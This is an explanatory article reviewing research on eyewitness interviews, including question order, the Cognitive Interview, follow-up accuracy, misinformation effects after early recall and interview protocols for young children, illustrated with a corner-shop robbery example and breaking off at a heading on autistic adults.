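While the customer talks, the officer saves his questions for later, even obvious ones. If he asks about the man's jacket while she is picturing the side door, she has to drop her line of thought and follow his. He takes only brief notes, because making her slow down could also interrupt her recall. He can show that he is listening by repeating a few of her words, but he tries not to sound pleased or disappointed, because either might tell her what he hopes to hear.

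Suppose she says, "I was over by the fridges. A man came in shouting, grabbed some money from the till and ran out at the side." When she stops, the officer waits, then asks, "Did anything else happen?" This prompt gives her another chance to remember without telling her anything about the robbery. The guidance says that prompts at this stage shouldn't include information the interviewer knows but the witness hasn't mentioned, if anyone could dispute it in court. The shopkeeper has told the officer that the man had a knife, but the officer doesn't mention it.

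The witness's account also helps the interviewer plan the rest of the interview. He learns where she was standing, what she noticed and which words she uses for things, and he can tailor his questions accordingly. He could not have done this if he had asked them first.

### Good and bad follow-ups

To follow up her sentence about the money, the officer could ask, "Which hand was the knife in when he grabbed the money?" This question presupposes a knife, so if she answers "the right", the officer can't tell whether she saw one.

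A better follow-up is, "You said he grabbed some money from the till. Tell me more about that part." Suppose she replies that he leaned over the counter, took the notes with his left hand and had something in the other. The officer can then say, "You said he had something in his other hand. Describe it as well as you can." If she describes a knife, the officer knows that he didn't suggest it. If she says it was something short and dark, he has learned that her view was limited.

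A follow-up question can be poor even if it contains no false detail. Asking "What colour was his jacket?" straight after the witness's sentence about the till changes the subject and will probably get a one-word answer. The question would fit better after "You mentioned a man. Describe him for me", when she is already thinking about his appearance.

These better follow-ups are witness-compatible questions because each one concerns something the customer has mentioned. Witness-compatible questioning also means using her words and following the way she seems to remember the event. While she is picturing the till, the officer asks about everything that happened there before moving on to the side door. The UK Government also tells interviewers to divide the account into topics and finish one before starting another. Within each topic, interviewers begin with an open request and then ask narrower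 questions, such as "What was he wearing?", if they still need to know. They should use forced-choice and leading questions only as a last resort, and avoid asking several questions at once.

Witness-compatible questioning is hard to do well. In *Enhancing the Cognitive Interview with an alternative procedure to witness-compatible questioning*, Paulo, Albuquerque and colleagues (2017) point out that the interviewer has to listen, plan the next question and perhaps take notes at the same time. They cite Ronald Fisher's view that it is probably the most difficult skill in the Cognitive Interview. An officer who struggles may ask too many questions of his own, which encourages the witness to say less. The technique also has less direct support than its popularity might suggest. Caso and colleagues found much higher accuracy on compatible questions, but this may be because witnesses mention the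 things they saw best.

### Details the witness has not raised

If the customer still hasn't mentioned a weapon, the officer needs to ask, because a weapon would make the robbery more serious. He can begin with a question that doesn't name one, such as "What, if anything, was he holding?" If her answer doesn't make this clear, he can ask whether she saw a weapon, and only then whether she saw a knife. Each question reveals more than the last, so he stops as soon as he has a usable answer. A recording of the interview will show how much he revealed before she mentioned a knife.

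Other useful questions may have little to do with her memory of the robbery. He might want to know whether she had seen the man around the neighbourhood before, or who usually works in the shop. The UK Government puts these questions after all those about the incident, because they could distract the witness from remembering what happened and the court usually won't need the answers as evidence.

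An emergency can justify asking specific questions before the free account. If a robber has just run off, the first officer at the scene may have to ask the witness about a weapon immediately to protect other people. The officer should then record the exact question, so that whoever later takes the full account knows what the witness has already heard.

### How the Cognitive Interview builds on this order

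The Cognitive Interview follows the same sequence. According to the UK Government, an interviewer who drops its special memory techniques is left with the ordinary phased interview. Fisher and Geiselman's original version had four techniques: reporting everything, reinstating the context, recalling the event in different orders and trying to recall it from a different perspective. An interviewer might ask the witness to work backwards from the robber's escape after she has given her free account.

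Fisher and Geiselman later added advice on communication, because they found that good communication was often missing from police interviews. Their additions include witness-compatible questioning and transferring control to the witness. To transfer control, the interviewer tells the witness that she is the one with the information and should do most of the talking.

The Cognitive Interview has performed well in experiments. In a 1999 meta-analysis, which is a study that combines the results of many others, Köhnken, Milne and colleagues covered 55 comparisons with nearly 2,500 interviewees. They expressed differences in standard deviations so that studies with different scoring could be compared. The Cognitive Interview increased correct details by 0.87 standard deviations and incorrect details by 0.28. If scores are normally distributed, the average person in a Cognitive Interview gave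 more correct details than about 81% of people in the comparison interviews, and more incorrect details than about 61%. Accuracy was 85% in the Cognitive Interview and 82% in the others, so people made more mistakes because they said more. Kontogianni and colleagues report that this analysis and a later one from 2010 both found more correct details and sometimes more errors.

These results can't show how much the order of questions contributes. A witness in a Cognitive Interview may get better rapport, clearer instructions, help reinstating the context, more open questions and several extra attempts to remember. Any of these could increase the number of correct details. If the comparison interview also starts with a free account, the order doesn't differ, and the whole benefit must come from something else.

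Researchers have removed parts of the Cognitive Interview to see what each one adds. Paulo and colleagues cite one study in which a shorter version without the extra recall attempts lost only 13% of the information. In another, people who weren't asked to recall the event in a different order or from another perspective remembered just as much, with higher accuracy. An experimenter could similarly test the order of questions by keeping every part of the interview and moving only the free account.

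### What follow-up questions add

Most experiments on the Cognitive Interview report totals for the whole interview, so they don't show where the mistakes occur. In two experiments, Kontogianni and colleagues scored the first account and the follow-ups separately. The interviewers asked only open follow-ups based on the witness's own words. For example, if a witness had described a robber in a red jumper, the interviewer asked to hear more about him.

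In the first experiment, 50 people watched an 80-second film in which a group of men surround a woman and steal her laptop bag. Ten minutes later, half of them gave an ordinary free account. The others used a timeline, placing cards about people and actions along a line printed on cardboard. Everyone was told not to guess. An interviewer then asked three to five follow-up questions, accepted "I don't know" as an answer, and finally asked whether they had anything else to report.

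The second experiment tested whether a further warning would make the follow-up answers more accurate. Sixty people watched a film of just over four minutes about a group planning and carrying out a bomb attack, and all used the timeline. Before the follow-up questions, half received written instructions not to guess, to withhold answers if they wished, and to be only as precise as they could be accurately. They practised by describing the researcher's shoes.

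The table shows the average number of details per person. The accuracy figures are the average number of correct details divided by the average total.

| Group | First account: correct | First account: wrong | First account: accuracy | Follow-ups: correct | Follow-ups: wrong | Follow-ups: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, timeline | 67.3 | 8.8 | 88% | 14.7 | 4.0 | 79% |
| Experiment 1, free recall | 56.6 | 8.7 | 87% | 15.6 | 4.8 | 76% |
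| Experiment 2, extra instructions | 40.1 | 6.6 | 86% | 11.5 | 3.2 | 78% |
| Experiment 2, no extra instructions | 44.3 | 5.7 | 89% | 11.6 | 2.9 | 80% |

Follow-ups supplied 18% to 22% of all correct details in the first experiment and 21% to 22% in the second. In both experiments, the new details were significantly less accurate than the first account.

The size of the drop in accuracy in the first experiment is uncertain. Kontogianni and colleagues report average accuracy of 83% for the first account and about 60% for the follow-ups, a difference of 23 points, but 85% to 86% for the whole interview. These figures are inconsistent, because a witness's overall accuracy has to lie between her accuracy in the two stages. The numbers of details in the table imply a drop of about 10 points, which seems more likely because it is closer to the 12.5-point drop reported in the second experiment,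 from 87.5% to 75%.

The extra instructions made no significant difference. Average follow-up accuracy was 73% with them and 77% without. Perhaps people were already withholding answers they doubted, since everyone could decline to answer. The experiment was also too small to reliably detect anything but a large effect, so a modest benefit remains possible.

Kontogianni and colleagues suspect that a follow-up question makes people feel they should provide something new and so lower their report criterion. This is plausible, but as in other comparisons of free accounts with later questions, the details left for the second stage may simply have been harder to remember. A comparison group asked only "Is there anything else?" would help to separate these explanations. The experiments do show that accuracy can fall even when the questions are open, suggest nothing and concern topics the witness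 has raised.

The participants' confidence did not reflect the drop. In the second experiment, they rated their confidence at about 70% on average for both their first account and their follow-up answers. They gave both ratings at the end, so the first may have influenced the second. Still, an officer who asks the customer how sure she is of her answers overall may not learn that the later ones are weaker. Whether she says "I think" when she gives a particular detail is probably a better guide to how reliable that detail is.

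### When to stop asking

In both of Kontogianni and colleagues' experiments, asking follow-up questions after the free account increased correct details by about a quarter and mistakes by about a half. Accuracy for the whole interview fell by only about 2 percentage points, to 85%, because most of the details still came from the free account. An officer deciding whether to keep asking questions should look at the accuracy of the new details, since overall accuracy changes slowly.

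A simple calculation shows when another detail is worth having. Let *p* be the chance that a new detail is correct, *b* the benefit of a correct detail and *c* the cost of a wrong one. On average, the detail helps if:

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

The counts for the first experiment suggest that 77% of new details are correct. At that accuracy, asking is worthwhile as long as a wrong detail does less than about 3.4 times as much harm as a correct one does good. The limit is about 7 times for the first account, which was 88% correct, and only about 1.2 times for the incompatible questions in Caso and colleagues' experiment, which people had to answer even if they were guessing.

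The harm a wrong answer does depends on how the officer uses it. If the customer says that the man turned left outside the side door, the officer can check the street's cameras, and may lose half an hour if she is mistaken. If she gives a doubtful description of the man's face and the police arrest someone because of it, a mistake does much more harm. Kontogianni and colleagues advise investigators to seek corroboration for details that emerge from follow-ups. This is easier if the officer's notes show which details came in the first account and which came later.

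Follow-up questions may also be a poor substitute for a good first account. In the first experiment, people who used the timeline initially gave about 11 more correct details than people who gave an ordinary free account, and they were still about 10 ahead after the follow-up questions. Rushing the customer's account and relying on questions to recover the rest might therefore lose information permanently.

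### Recalling by category

An interviewer who wants more detail can ask the witness to go through the event again, one category at a time. In this technique, called category clustering recall, she reports everything she remembers about the people, then the objects, actions, conversations and sounds in turn. The officer might say to the customer, "This time, start with the people. Tell me everything you remember about them, including what you've already told me." Remembering one object may help her remember others, and the officer doesn't have to invent a question for each.

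Paulo and colleagues compared this with witness-compatible questioning. They showed 44 Portuguese students a three-minute film of an armed bank robbery and interviewed them about 48 hours later. Everyone began with a free account. Half then answered about nine open questions and two closed ones on average, while the others recalled the film again by category. Later, the questioned group recalled the event in reverse order and from a different perspective, while the category group only tried to remember anything more.

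Over the whole interview, the category group gave an average of 93.2 correct details, about 25% of the 378 on the scoring list, and the questioned group gave 79.3, about 21%. Both groups were over 90% accurate, and the category group invented fewer details. Unusually, the category group gave more new correct details when recalling by category than in their first free account.

The later recall attempts added little. Recalling events in reverse order produced about five new correct details, changing perspective produced two, and asking for anything else produced less than one. The traditional techniques did slightly better by this measure, but the category group had already reported more, so it had less left to add.

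The groups differed in both the questioning stage and the later attempts, so the total doesn't isolate the effect of clustering. The second-stage scores do, and they clearly favoured clustering. However, a single expert carried out every interview and decided how many questions to ask, and clustering took about six minutes longer than the questions did. Its advantage might be smaller if the interviewer asked more questions, or asked specifically about sounds and conversations.

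Paulo, Jones and Mendes tested clustering as the only form of recall, which challenges the usual advice more because it replaces the free account altogether. Two days after watching a film of a bank robbery, 69 British students each gave one account, after receiving the same ground rules and help with context. One group recalled freely and another by category. A third used location clustering, reporting in turn on the street outside, the bank entrance, the customer area and the back of the bank.

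| Type of recall | Correct details | About people | About objects | About locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall | 33.5 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 1.7 |
| By category | 43.3 | 15.7 | 9.6 | 2.5 |
| By location | 51.0 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 4.1 |

Accuracy was high and similar in all three groups. The main statistical test compared the two clustering groups combined with free recall, so it doesn't show that each method increased the total by itself. In separate tests, clustering by category increased details about people, and clustering by location increased details about people, objects and places. An experiment with 66 people, *Testing a modified cognitive interview with category clustering recall in Iran*, also replaced the first free account with category clustering, and the results favoured clustering over free recall.

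A free account may therefore not be the fullest first account an officer can get, but both forms of clustering make the account somewhat less independent of the interviewer. "Tell me about the people" reveals almost nothing, since any robbery involves people, but "Tell me about the back of the bank" signals to the witness that this area matters, and the interviewer can ask it only if he already knows where the crime took place. None of these experiments used a false cue or tested whether the categories led witnesses to report details they would otherwise have left out as doubtful.

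With the shop customer, the officer's safest choice is probably to take a free account first and then use categories, as in the Portuguese experiment. He then has a record of what she said unprompted, and the categories give her another chance to mention the gloves before he asks about them.

### Whether interviewers follow the sequence

Police officers don't necessarily use all the techniques they learn. Paulo and colleagues cite surveys in which officers often found the change of order and the change of perspective ineffective, slow and difficult to use, and some complained of too little training. The UK Government tells interviewers that they don't have to use the whole Cognitive Interview, and that one technique done well is better than all of them done badly. Category clustering may suit less experienced officers because it needs little more than a clear instruction.

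It is harder to say how often officers ask for a free account before specific questions. The Australian Psychological Society's figure, that about one question in ten is open, covers the type of question but not when it was asked. To measure compliance, researchers would need to record when the interviewer first made an open request, what the interviewer had already revealed, and how long the witness spoke before being interrupted.

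## Effects of a first account on memory days or weeks later

The customer in the corner shop will probably have to describe the robbery more than once. She may speak to an officer that afternoon, give a fuller statement a week later and then wait a long time for a trial. *Telling a good story* (LaPaglia and Chan, 2019) reports that cases in New York City took an average of over 600 days to reach a jury in 2016. Meanwhile, she will forget some of what she saw, talk to other people and perhaps read about the robbery in the news. Giving an early account should help protect her memory, but in some experiments it has made people more likely to accept false details they encountered later.

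### Why an early account should help

Recalling something usually makes it easier to recall again, which psychologists call the testing effect. In one explanation, a memory is a network of linked details, and each time the customer recalls the man's gloves, she strengthens her memory of them and their links to the rest of the robbery. However, retrieval-induced forgetting may make some related details harder to recall. The benefit of recalling tends to be larger after a longer delay, when people who haven't practised recalling the event have forgotten more.

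A stronger memory should also be harder to distort. If the customer has already told the officer about black gloves, she should notice the discrepancy when she reads in a newspaper that the man's hands were bare. Most experiments on the misinformation effect couldn't test this because participants read or heard false details right after watching the event, without describing it first. Real witnesses have often described the event to someone before they encounter false details.

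### A first test that made people easier to mislead

In *Recalling a Witnessed Event Increases Eyewitness Suggestibility* (2009), Chan, Thomas and Bulevich showed 36 students about 40 minutes of the television thriller *24*, including a scene in which a terrorist uses a hypodermic syringe on a flight attendant. Half of the students then spent 12 minutes answering questions about 24 details, such as what the terrorist had used to knock out the flight attendant. They could leave answers blank, and nobody told them whether they were right. The other half played Tetris during that time.

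After about 25 minutes of other tasks, everyone heard an eight-minute recording that the researchers described as a recap of the episode. It gave eight of the 24 details correctly, left out eight and changed eight. In one version, for example, the terrorist used a chloroform rag. The researchers then asked everyone the 24 questions and told them to report what had been in the video.

In the first test, students got 63% of the answers right, and only 3% of their answers happened to match the false details they would later hear in a recording. In the final test, students who had taken the first test gave the false version of a changed detail about 20 percentage points more often than those who had played Tetris. The first test didn't help much with details that the recording left out. Students who had taken it got 65% of these right, compared with 62% for those who had played Tetris.

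The same effect, called retrieval-enhanced suggestibility, appeared among 60 older adults with an average age of about 73. The two groups differed somewhat in vocabulary, so the researchers also compared 25 people from each group with matching average scores. Those who had taken the first test reported 50% of the false details, compared with 32% for those who hadn't.

### How recall could let false details in

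Chan and colleagues suggest that the first test helped people learn the misinformation. A student who has just tried to remember how the terrorist knocked out the flight attendant will probably pay more attention when the recording reaches that point. Recalling the episode may also help her keep it separate from the recording, so that it interferes less with learning the new material. *Retrieval practice enhances new learning* reviews this "forward effect" of testing, in which recalling one set of material helps people learn the next. The effect is useful to a student who has two chapters to learn, but not to a witness if the second version of the event is wrong.

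They also suggest that recalling a memory makes it temporarily unstable, so new information can disrupt it before it settles again, a process called reconsolidation.

To separate the two explanations, the researchers repeated the experiment with 48 students and changed the instructions for the final test. Students now had to write down everything they remembered in answer to each question, whether or not they thought it was true, so someone who remembered both the syringe and the rag could report both.

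Students who had taken the first test reported the false details 21 points more often, which fits the idea that they had learned them better. They recalled the true versions of the changed details about as often as the other group did (54% compared with 52%). But the first test had improved their recall by 13 points for details that the recording left out, so the recording may have cancelled out the benefit of practice for the details it changed. Chan and colleagues take this as tentative evidence for reconsolidation. Alternatively, the well-learned false answers may sometimes have stopped the true ones from coming to mind.

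A third explanation is that people who have taken a test trust the later account more. A student who wasn't sure about the syringe might assume the recording gave the right answer. That would have been reasonable, since the researchers called it a recap and didn't warn anyone that parts of it were untrue. The customer might do the same if a police officer told her what the shopkeeper had seen.

### When the first account is free recall

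In these experiments, people answered the same specific questions before and after the misinformation. Starting with a free account might be safer. If the customer never mentions the man's gloves, nothing has drawn her attention to them before she reads that his hands were bare. Chan and colleagues used this argument to explain why an earlier experiment that began with free recall did not find the effect.

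Wilford, Chan and Tuhn (2014), in *Retrieval Enhances Eyewitness Suggestibility to Misinformation in Free and Cued Recall*, tested the idea in three experiments, each comparing people who had taken an initial test with people who hadn't. In the first experiment, the initial and final tests both used specific questions. In the second, the initial test used free recall and the final test used specific questions. In the third, both tests used free recall.

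Starting with free recall did not prevent the effect. In all three experiments, people who had taken an initial test later reported more misinformation about peripheral details. For central details, the increase was statistically significant only when the researchers combined data from the three experiments. Peripheral details may still matter to the police, since the colour of a robber's jacket, for example, can help them find him.

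The third experiment also shows that people put false details into a free account without a question to prompt them. Loftus's work on the barn could not show this, because the final question always named the false object. In a more recent experiment, reported in *Shared memories of event details in the human brain are altered*, people also gave one free account before reading misinformation and another afterwards, and the second contained more of the misinformation.

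Even a careful first interview may not protect witnesses from later misinformation. In *Misleading Suggestions Can Alter Later Memory Reports Even Following a Cognitive Interview*, LaPaglia, Wilford and colleagues (2014) found that people who first had a Cognitive Interview later reported more misinformation than people who had given no account.

These findings don't show that an officer should begin with specific questions. The experiments compared a first account with no account, and in a full interview the witness answers specific questions whether they come before or after free recall.

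### The Self-Administered Interview

Police often can't interview every witness on the day of a crime. Fiona Gabbert, Lorraine Hope and Ronald Fisher developed the Self-Administered Interview for this situation. It is a booklet that witnesses fill in by themselves, ideally at the scene. Like a Cognitive Interview, it begins with instructions to reinstate the context and report everything. The witness then describes the offender, using an outline of a human figure, and sketches the scene. The last section has questions about vehicles, other witnesses and how well she could see.

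In one of the developers' early experiments, people who had completed the booklet recalled more correct details a week later than people who had given no first account. In another, people who had completed the booklet were more accurate in a later Cognitive Interview than people who had given an ordinary free account or none. Those who had given an ordinary free account were no more accurate than those who had given none.

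The benefit may depend on how the second interviewer asks for an account. Krix, Sauerland and colleagues (2014), in *Providing eyewitnesses with initial retrieval support*, showed 88 people a film of a laptop theft. Those who filled in the booklet gave an average of 81 correct details, while those who gave an ordinary free account averaged 59. A week later, everyone gave a free account, and both groups averaged about 55. The researchers suspected that the booklet group still remembered more but didn't report it because they were asked only briefly for a free account.

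A follow-up experiment with 81 people used a more thorough second interview, in which they either filled in the booklet or gave a free account and then answered questions. This time, people who had begun with the booklet were more accurate a week later (86.0% against 83.8%) and made about five fewer mistakes, but they still didn't give significantly more correct details.

Several studies have also found that people who completed the booklet were later less open to misinformation. But these studies compared the booklet with giving no first account, so any early account might have had the same effect. Bird, Wiener and Attard-Johnson (2024), in *The efficacy of the Self-Administered Interview in minimising the misinformation effect*, also tested a free account. Psychology students watched a three-minute video online in which two men trick their way into an elderly couple's home. They then completed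 the booklet, wrote a free account or did neither. One to two weeks later, they answered 24 multiple-choice questions, each with an "I don't know" option.

The first experiment had 114 participants and included no misinformation. In the second, 141 participants read a news article about the burglary shortly before the questions. The article gave false versions of eight details, such as the make of the burglars' car, and these were then included among the possible answers.

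| Answers after one to two weeks | Booklet | Free account | No first account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: correct | 57.9% | 60.5% | 54.0% |
| Experiment 1: wrong | 21.7% | 23.2% | 32.1% |
| Experiment 1: "I don't know" | 20.4% | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| Experiment 2: correct | 54.7% | 56.6% | 52.7% |
| Experiment 2: wrong, apart from the article's false details | 16.7% | 19.7% | 24.1% |
| Experiment 2: false detail chosen, out of the eight changed | 29.7% | 28.4% | 28.5% |

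In the first experiment, an early account of either kind reduced mistakes, though it didn't significantly increase correct answers. Excluding "I don't know" replies, accuracy was about 72% with an early account and 63% without one. The booklet had produced a much fuller description of the burglars on the day, but it gave no clear advantage over free recall later.

In the second experiment, an early account again reduced ordinary mistakes, but it did not make people noticeably more or less vulnerable to misinformation from the article. The variation between participants suggests that the true effect of the booklet lies between about 8 points less misinformation and 10 points more, so an increase of 20 points like the one in the *24* experiments looks unlikely here. A modest effect in either direction remains possible, because Bird and colleagues chose their sample size to detect large effects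 and used only eight questions to measure misinformation.

### Witnesses to a seizure

Doctors also rely on bystanders' descriptions to work out why someone lost consciousness, and a specialist may not see the patient until weeks later. Noble, Lane and colleagues (2026), in *Do witnesses of functional/dissociative seizures recall them accurately?*, tested whether early questions would help bystanders remember. They showed 300 British adults a home video, nearly seven minutes long, of a woman having a functional seizure, which is easily mistaken for epilepsy but is neither epilepsy nor fainting.

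After nine minutes of other tasks, about as long as an ambulance might take to arrive, half of the participants typed a free account. The other half answered 15 questions about features such as the woman's eyes and limb movements. Either two or seven weeks later, 269 people from the two groups answered the same 15 questions. Five neurologists had watched the video to establish the correct answers.

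People who answered the questions on the day of the video got 67% right. The average was 59% after two weeks and 53% after seven. Some details faded much faster. On the day, 85% correctly answered whether the woman's eyes were closed, but only 41% did after seven weeks.

Starting with questions gave no advantage over starting with free recall. At follow-up, people who had begun with free recall got 57.6% right, compared with 54.7% for those who had begun with questions. The 2.9-point difference was not statistically significant, and the plausible range runs from 6.3 points in favour of free recall to 0.5 points in favour of questions.

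This is surprising, because one group had already practised the exact questions in the final test. But a third of that group's first answers were wrong and nobody corrected them, so the group may have practised some mistakes. The group that gave a free account also happened to include more people who had seen a suspected seizure in person, about 45% against 33%.

In an earlier experiment with a video of an epileptic seizure, the same research group found that early questions improved later recall by about 7% compared with free recall. Noble and colleagues suggest that questions may work better for epileptic seizures of this kind because they are shorter and more alike. It is hard to know whether this explanation is right because each experiment used only one video.

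An ambulance crew with little time could therefore reasonably ask for a free account and write it down. However, neither experiment gave participants misleading information. Everyone in the functional-seizure experiment also gave some kind of first account, so that experiment can't show whether free recall helped more than giving no first account.

### Why the results differ

Differences in the first test may explain part of the disagreement. Chan and colleagues asked about exactly the details that the recording would later change. Witnesses who give a free account or fill in the booklet choose more of the details themselves, so fewer of the changed details are likely to stand out when witnesses encounter a false version. The results of Wilford and colleagues suggest that this at most reduces the risk.

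The studies also differed in timing. In the *24* experiments, people received the misinformation less than an hour after the first test and took the final test straight afterwards, whereas Bird and colleagues waited at least a week before presenting the article. *The effect of testing can increase or decrease misinformation susceptibility* identifies the retention interval, how long people have to remember the material, as one factor that can reverse the effect of testing.

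The effect of a first test also seems to depend on how misinformation reaches people. LaPaglia and Chan found that a first test increased suggestibility when the later story or questions brought back the context of the event, but not when they contained little of it. Putting the contextual details in random order also removed the effect. Earlier results had suggested that a first test makes people vulnerable to false details in a story but protects them against false details in questions, but LaPaglia and Chan found that the amount of context was the important difference. A neighbour's vivid retelling of the whole robbery may therefore be riskier for the customer than a stray remark about a knife.

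The type of final test can also affect the result. Chan, Wilford and Hughes (2012), in *Retrieval Can Increase or Decrease Suggestibility Depending on How Memory is Tested*, set out to explain why a first test can improve people's memory of where they learned something, yet also make them report more misinformation. Someone who remembers both the syringe and the rag may give the wrong answer when asked only what the terrorist used, but the right one when asked where they learned of each.

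A warning might help for the same reason. The tested students in the *24* experiments still remembered about as many true details as the untested students. The tested students could have tried to work out which version came from the video if the researchers had told them that parts of the recording were false.

### Recording the first account and protecting the next one

The experiment in which students reported everything they remembered gives a rough idea of when an early test does more good than harm. It added about 13 correct answers for every 100 details that the recording left out, and about 21 false ones for every 100 that it changed. If *q* is the share of details that a witness later hears wrongly, and she hears nothing about the rest, the test adds more correct details than false ones when:

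13 × (1 − *q*) > 21 × *q*

This holds as long as *q* is below about 38%, or below about 11% if a false detail does five times as much harm as a correct one does good. These figures come from students tested on a television programme within a couple of hours, so they may not apply to a witness giving evidence months later. But they suggest that the balance of good and harm depends heavily on what she hears in between.

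They also leave out the main reason to take an early account, which is that the officer can keep it. If the customer describes the robbery on the day and later comes to believe a newspaper's version, the officer still has a recording of what she first said. That recording should include anything she had already heard from other people.

The officer can then ask the witness not to compare memories with the shopkeeper or look for reports of the robbery online, and explain that other people's mistakes could get into her own account. She will probably hear something about it anyway, especially if she lives nearby.

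The next interviewer can begin by warning the witness that anything she has heard since her first account may be wrong. After she has given another free account, the interviewer can ask where she has heard or read about the robbery and how she knows any detail that wasn't in the first recording. If she mentions a knife for the first time, for example, the interviewer should find out whether she read about one in the local paper.

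## Witnesses who say little when asked an open question

If a witness says very little in free recall, the officer has almost nothing to record before asking cued questions. Suppose the customer's five-year-old son was standing with her by the fridges, and when the officer says "Tell me everything you remember", he replies "A man came" and stops. He may have noticed little or forgotten most of what he saw. Or he may have plenty to say but not realise that the officer wants to hear it.

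### What an open request demands

A question such as "What was he wearing?" sets the subject, supplies a retrieval cue and suggests how long the answer should be. When the request is open, the witness has to find her own cues, choose where to start, decide how much to say, keep events in order and judge which details matter to someone who wasn't there. She also has to keep track of what she has already said while she tries to remember more.

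Children may find an open question strange as well as difficult. *Conversational apprentices*, an article on interviewing children, points out that adults usually question children to check whether they have learned something the adults already know. A boy asked about a robbery may assume that the police officer already knows what happened, in which case "A man came" is a reasonable answer.

### Young children who answer later

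In *Child Witness Statement Quality*, Hutcheson, Baxter and colleagues (1995) asked 16 experienced professionals, half of them police officers, to interview Glasgow schoolchildren as they normally would. Earlier the same day, the children had watched actors stage one of two incidents. In one, two technicians argued and broke a projector. In the other, two strangers argued over an electric drill, and one later took it. The interviewers knew little more than that a projector was missing or that someone had found a drill outside.

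The researchers called a question general if it covered more than one point on their scoring list, and specific if it covered only one. They therefore classed "Can you tell me what he was wearing?" as general, although it is cued recall because it mentions a person. They also counted wrong details towards completeness, so their completeness figures are higher than the usual formula would give.

| Measure | Ages 5–6 | Ages 8–9 |
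|---|---|---|
| Children | 20 | 27 |
| Average number of questions | 69 | 74 |
| Completeness, including wrong details | 28.2% | 48.2% |
| Accuracy | 79.2% | 85.6% |
| General questions that produced no information | 51.5% | 24.9% |
| Correlation between specific questions and completeness | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| Correlation between specific questions and accuracy | −0.53 | −0.03 |

Multiplying completeness by accuracy gives a rough figure for correct details alone, about 22% for the younger children and 41% for the older ones. The real gap may be wider, because the researchers left out eight children who said nothing about the incident, six of them from the younger group.

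The younger children often knew more than their first answers suggested. Hutcheson and colleagues list 54 general questions that these children answered with silence, "don't know" or a plain "no". In 41 of these cases (76%), the child gave relevant information later in the interview. The older children did the same in 29 of 40 cases. Both counts look low. The younger children were asked an average of 11 general questions each and gave no information in reply to about half, which would make roughly 110 such questions rather than 54. The proportions are uncertain, but an interviewer still shouldn't drop a subject after one "don't know".

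Asking a larger number of specific questions didn't reliably help. Older children who were asked more of them gave fuller accounts that were no less accurate, but younger children who were asked more gave less accurate accounts that were not significantly fuller. The interviewers chose their own questions, so some may have asked more because a child was already confused. The study included only 20 younger children, so it could also have missed a moderate gain in the completeness of their accounts.

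Hutcheson and colleagues suspect that the interviewers were guessing what to ask, because the younger children had given them so little to follow up. They contrast this with an earlier study of a medical examination, in which the interviewer knew what had happened. In free recall, children left out most of the genital touching during the examination, and they mentioned it only when asked directly. Direct questions also produced a few false reports. A specific question is therefore more useful when the interviewer has independent grounds for asking it.

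### Teaching a child to give an open account

Researchers at the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD) developed a scripted way to get more from children before asking specific questions. Lamb, Orbach and colleagues (2007) describe it in *A structured forensic interview protocol improves the quality and informativeness of investigative interviews with children*. After explaining the ground rules, the interviewer asks the child to practise by describing a recent, neutral event in detail. The interviewer might ask the child to tell them everything about that morning, then ask for more about breakfast. The child learns that the interviewer wants long answers and doesn't know what happened.

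The interviewer then invites the child to tell him everything about the event under investigation. When the child stops, the interviewer uses a cued invitation, which repeats something the child has said and asks for more, such as "You said a man came. Tell me more about that." He moves on to questions such as "What colour was his jacket?" only when these prompts stop producing information, and only if the child has mentioned a jacket. He asks yes/no and forced-choice questions last, if he still needs an essential detail.

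Actions make better cues than people or objects for children of all ages, according to Lamb and colleagues. "Tell me about the shouting" should therefore work better than "Tell me about the man". Asking a child to describe what happened between two moments helps only from about age eight, perhaps because younger children don't understand time well enough.

Field studies in Canada, Israel, the UK and the US compared interviews about similar incidents conducted with and without the protocol. With the protocol, interviewers used at least three times as many open prompts and about half as many yes/no, forced-choice and suggestive questions. Preschool children gave about half of their relevant details in response to open prompts. This figure includes cued invitations, which Lamb and colleagues count as free recall. In one study, children aged four to six gave fewer details than older children,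 but about the same share came from open prompts.

This is good evidence that young children can answer open requests if the interviewer prepares them and keeps asking. But the protocol's developers wrote this review. The protocol also changes the preparation, wording and order of questions together. Interviewers received continuing training and feedback too, and their interviews got worse within six months of the feedback ending. The results therefore can't show how much of the benefit comes from delaying specific questions.

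The protocol can't help much if a child doesn't want to talk. Lamb and colleagues report that more than a third of suspected abuse victims don't disclose abuse in a formal interview, even when there is clear evidence of it. A revised version of the protocol gives more attention to reluctance. According to *Forensic Interview Techniques in Child Sexual Abuse Cases*, a review of interview methods, the revised version moves rapport-building before the ground rules and encourages the interviewer to be supportive throughout.

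### Checking accuracy when nobody knows what happened

Researchers seldom have a recording of suspected abuse, so most field studies count details without knowing whether they are true. To estimate error, some researchers have counted how often children contradict themselves, since two incompatible statements can't both be right. They found more contradictions in answers to yes/no, forced-choice and suggestive questions than to open invitations. This method misses any mistake that a child repeats consistently.

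*Does the type of prompt affect the accuracy of information* (2007) compared the accounts of 43 victims, with an average age of nearly ten, with those of 52 young people who admitted abusing them. The abusers were more likely to confirm details from open invitations than details from more focused questions. But they didn't mention 66.6% of the victims' details, and the type of prompt had no similar effect on how often they contradicted the victims. Children may also describe the main events in their open accounts, and an abuser is more likely to mention those. The confirmations are therefore some evidence, but not strong evidence, that open invitations produce more accurate details.

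Brown, Lamb and colleagues (2013), in *The NICHD Investigative Interview Protocol*, provide a better test because they checked children's answers against a video of the event. They had 128 children aged five to seven dress up as pirates and be photographed at school, and interviewers used the protocol to ask about it four to six weeks later. Answers to general invitations, such as "Tell me everything that happened" and "Tell me more", were the most accurate, at about 88%. Answers to cued invitations and narrower questions were about 80% to 82% accurate, though cued invitations produced more details per prompt than the narrower questions. Answers to cued invitations may have been less accurate than those to general invitations partly because they included more minor details, such as the colours of the costume, which the children got wrong more often.

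The researchers also varied how the interviewer prepared the children. Some practised describing their day in response to open invitations, some practised by answering short questions, and some only chatted with the interviewer in response to open invitations. Children who practised open narration gave more details per prompt than those who only chatted, and their interviews took about 15 minutes instead of 21. They didn't give significantly more information in total.

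Practising with short questions had a possible disadvantage. The interviewers asked every child about a class trip to a fire station that had never happened, either before or after asking about the photographs. Children who had practised with short questions were 88% accurate about the photographs when asked about them first, and 70% accurate when asked about the fire station first. The other two groups showed no significant difference. Only 27 children practised with short questions, so the evidence for an order effect is preliminary.

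### Autistic adults

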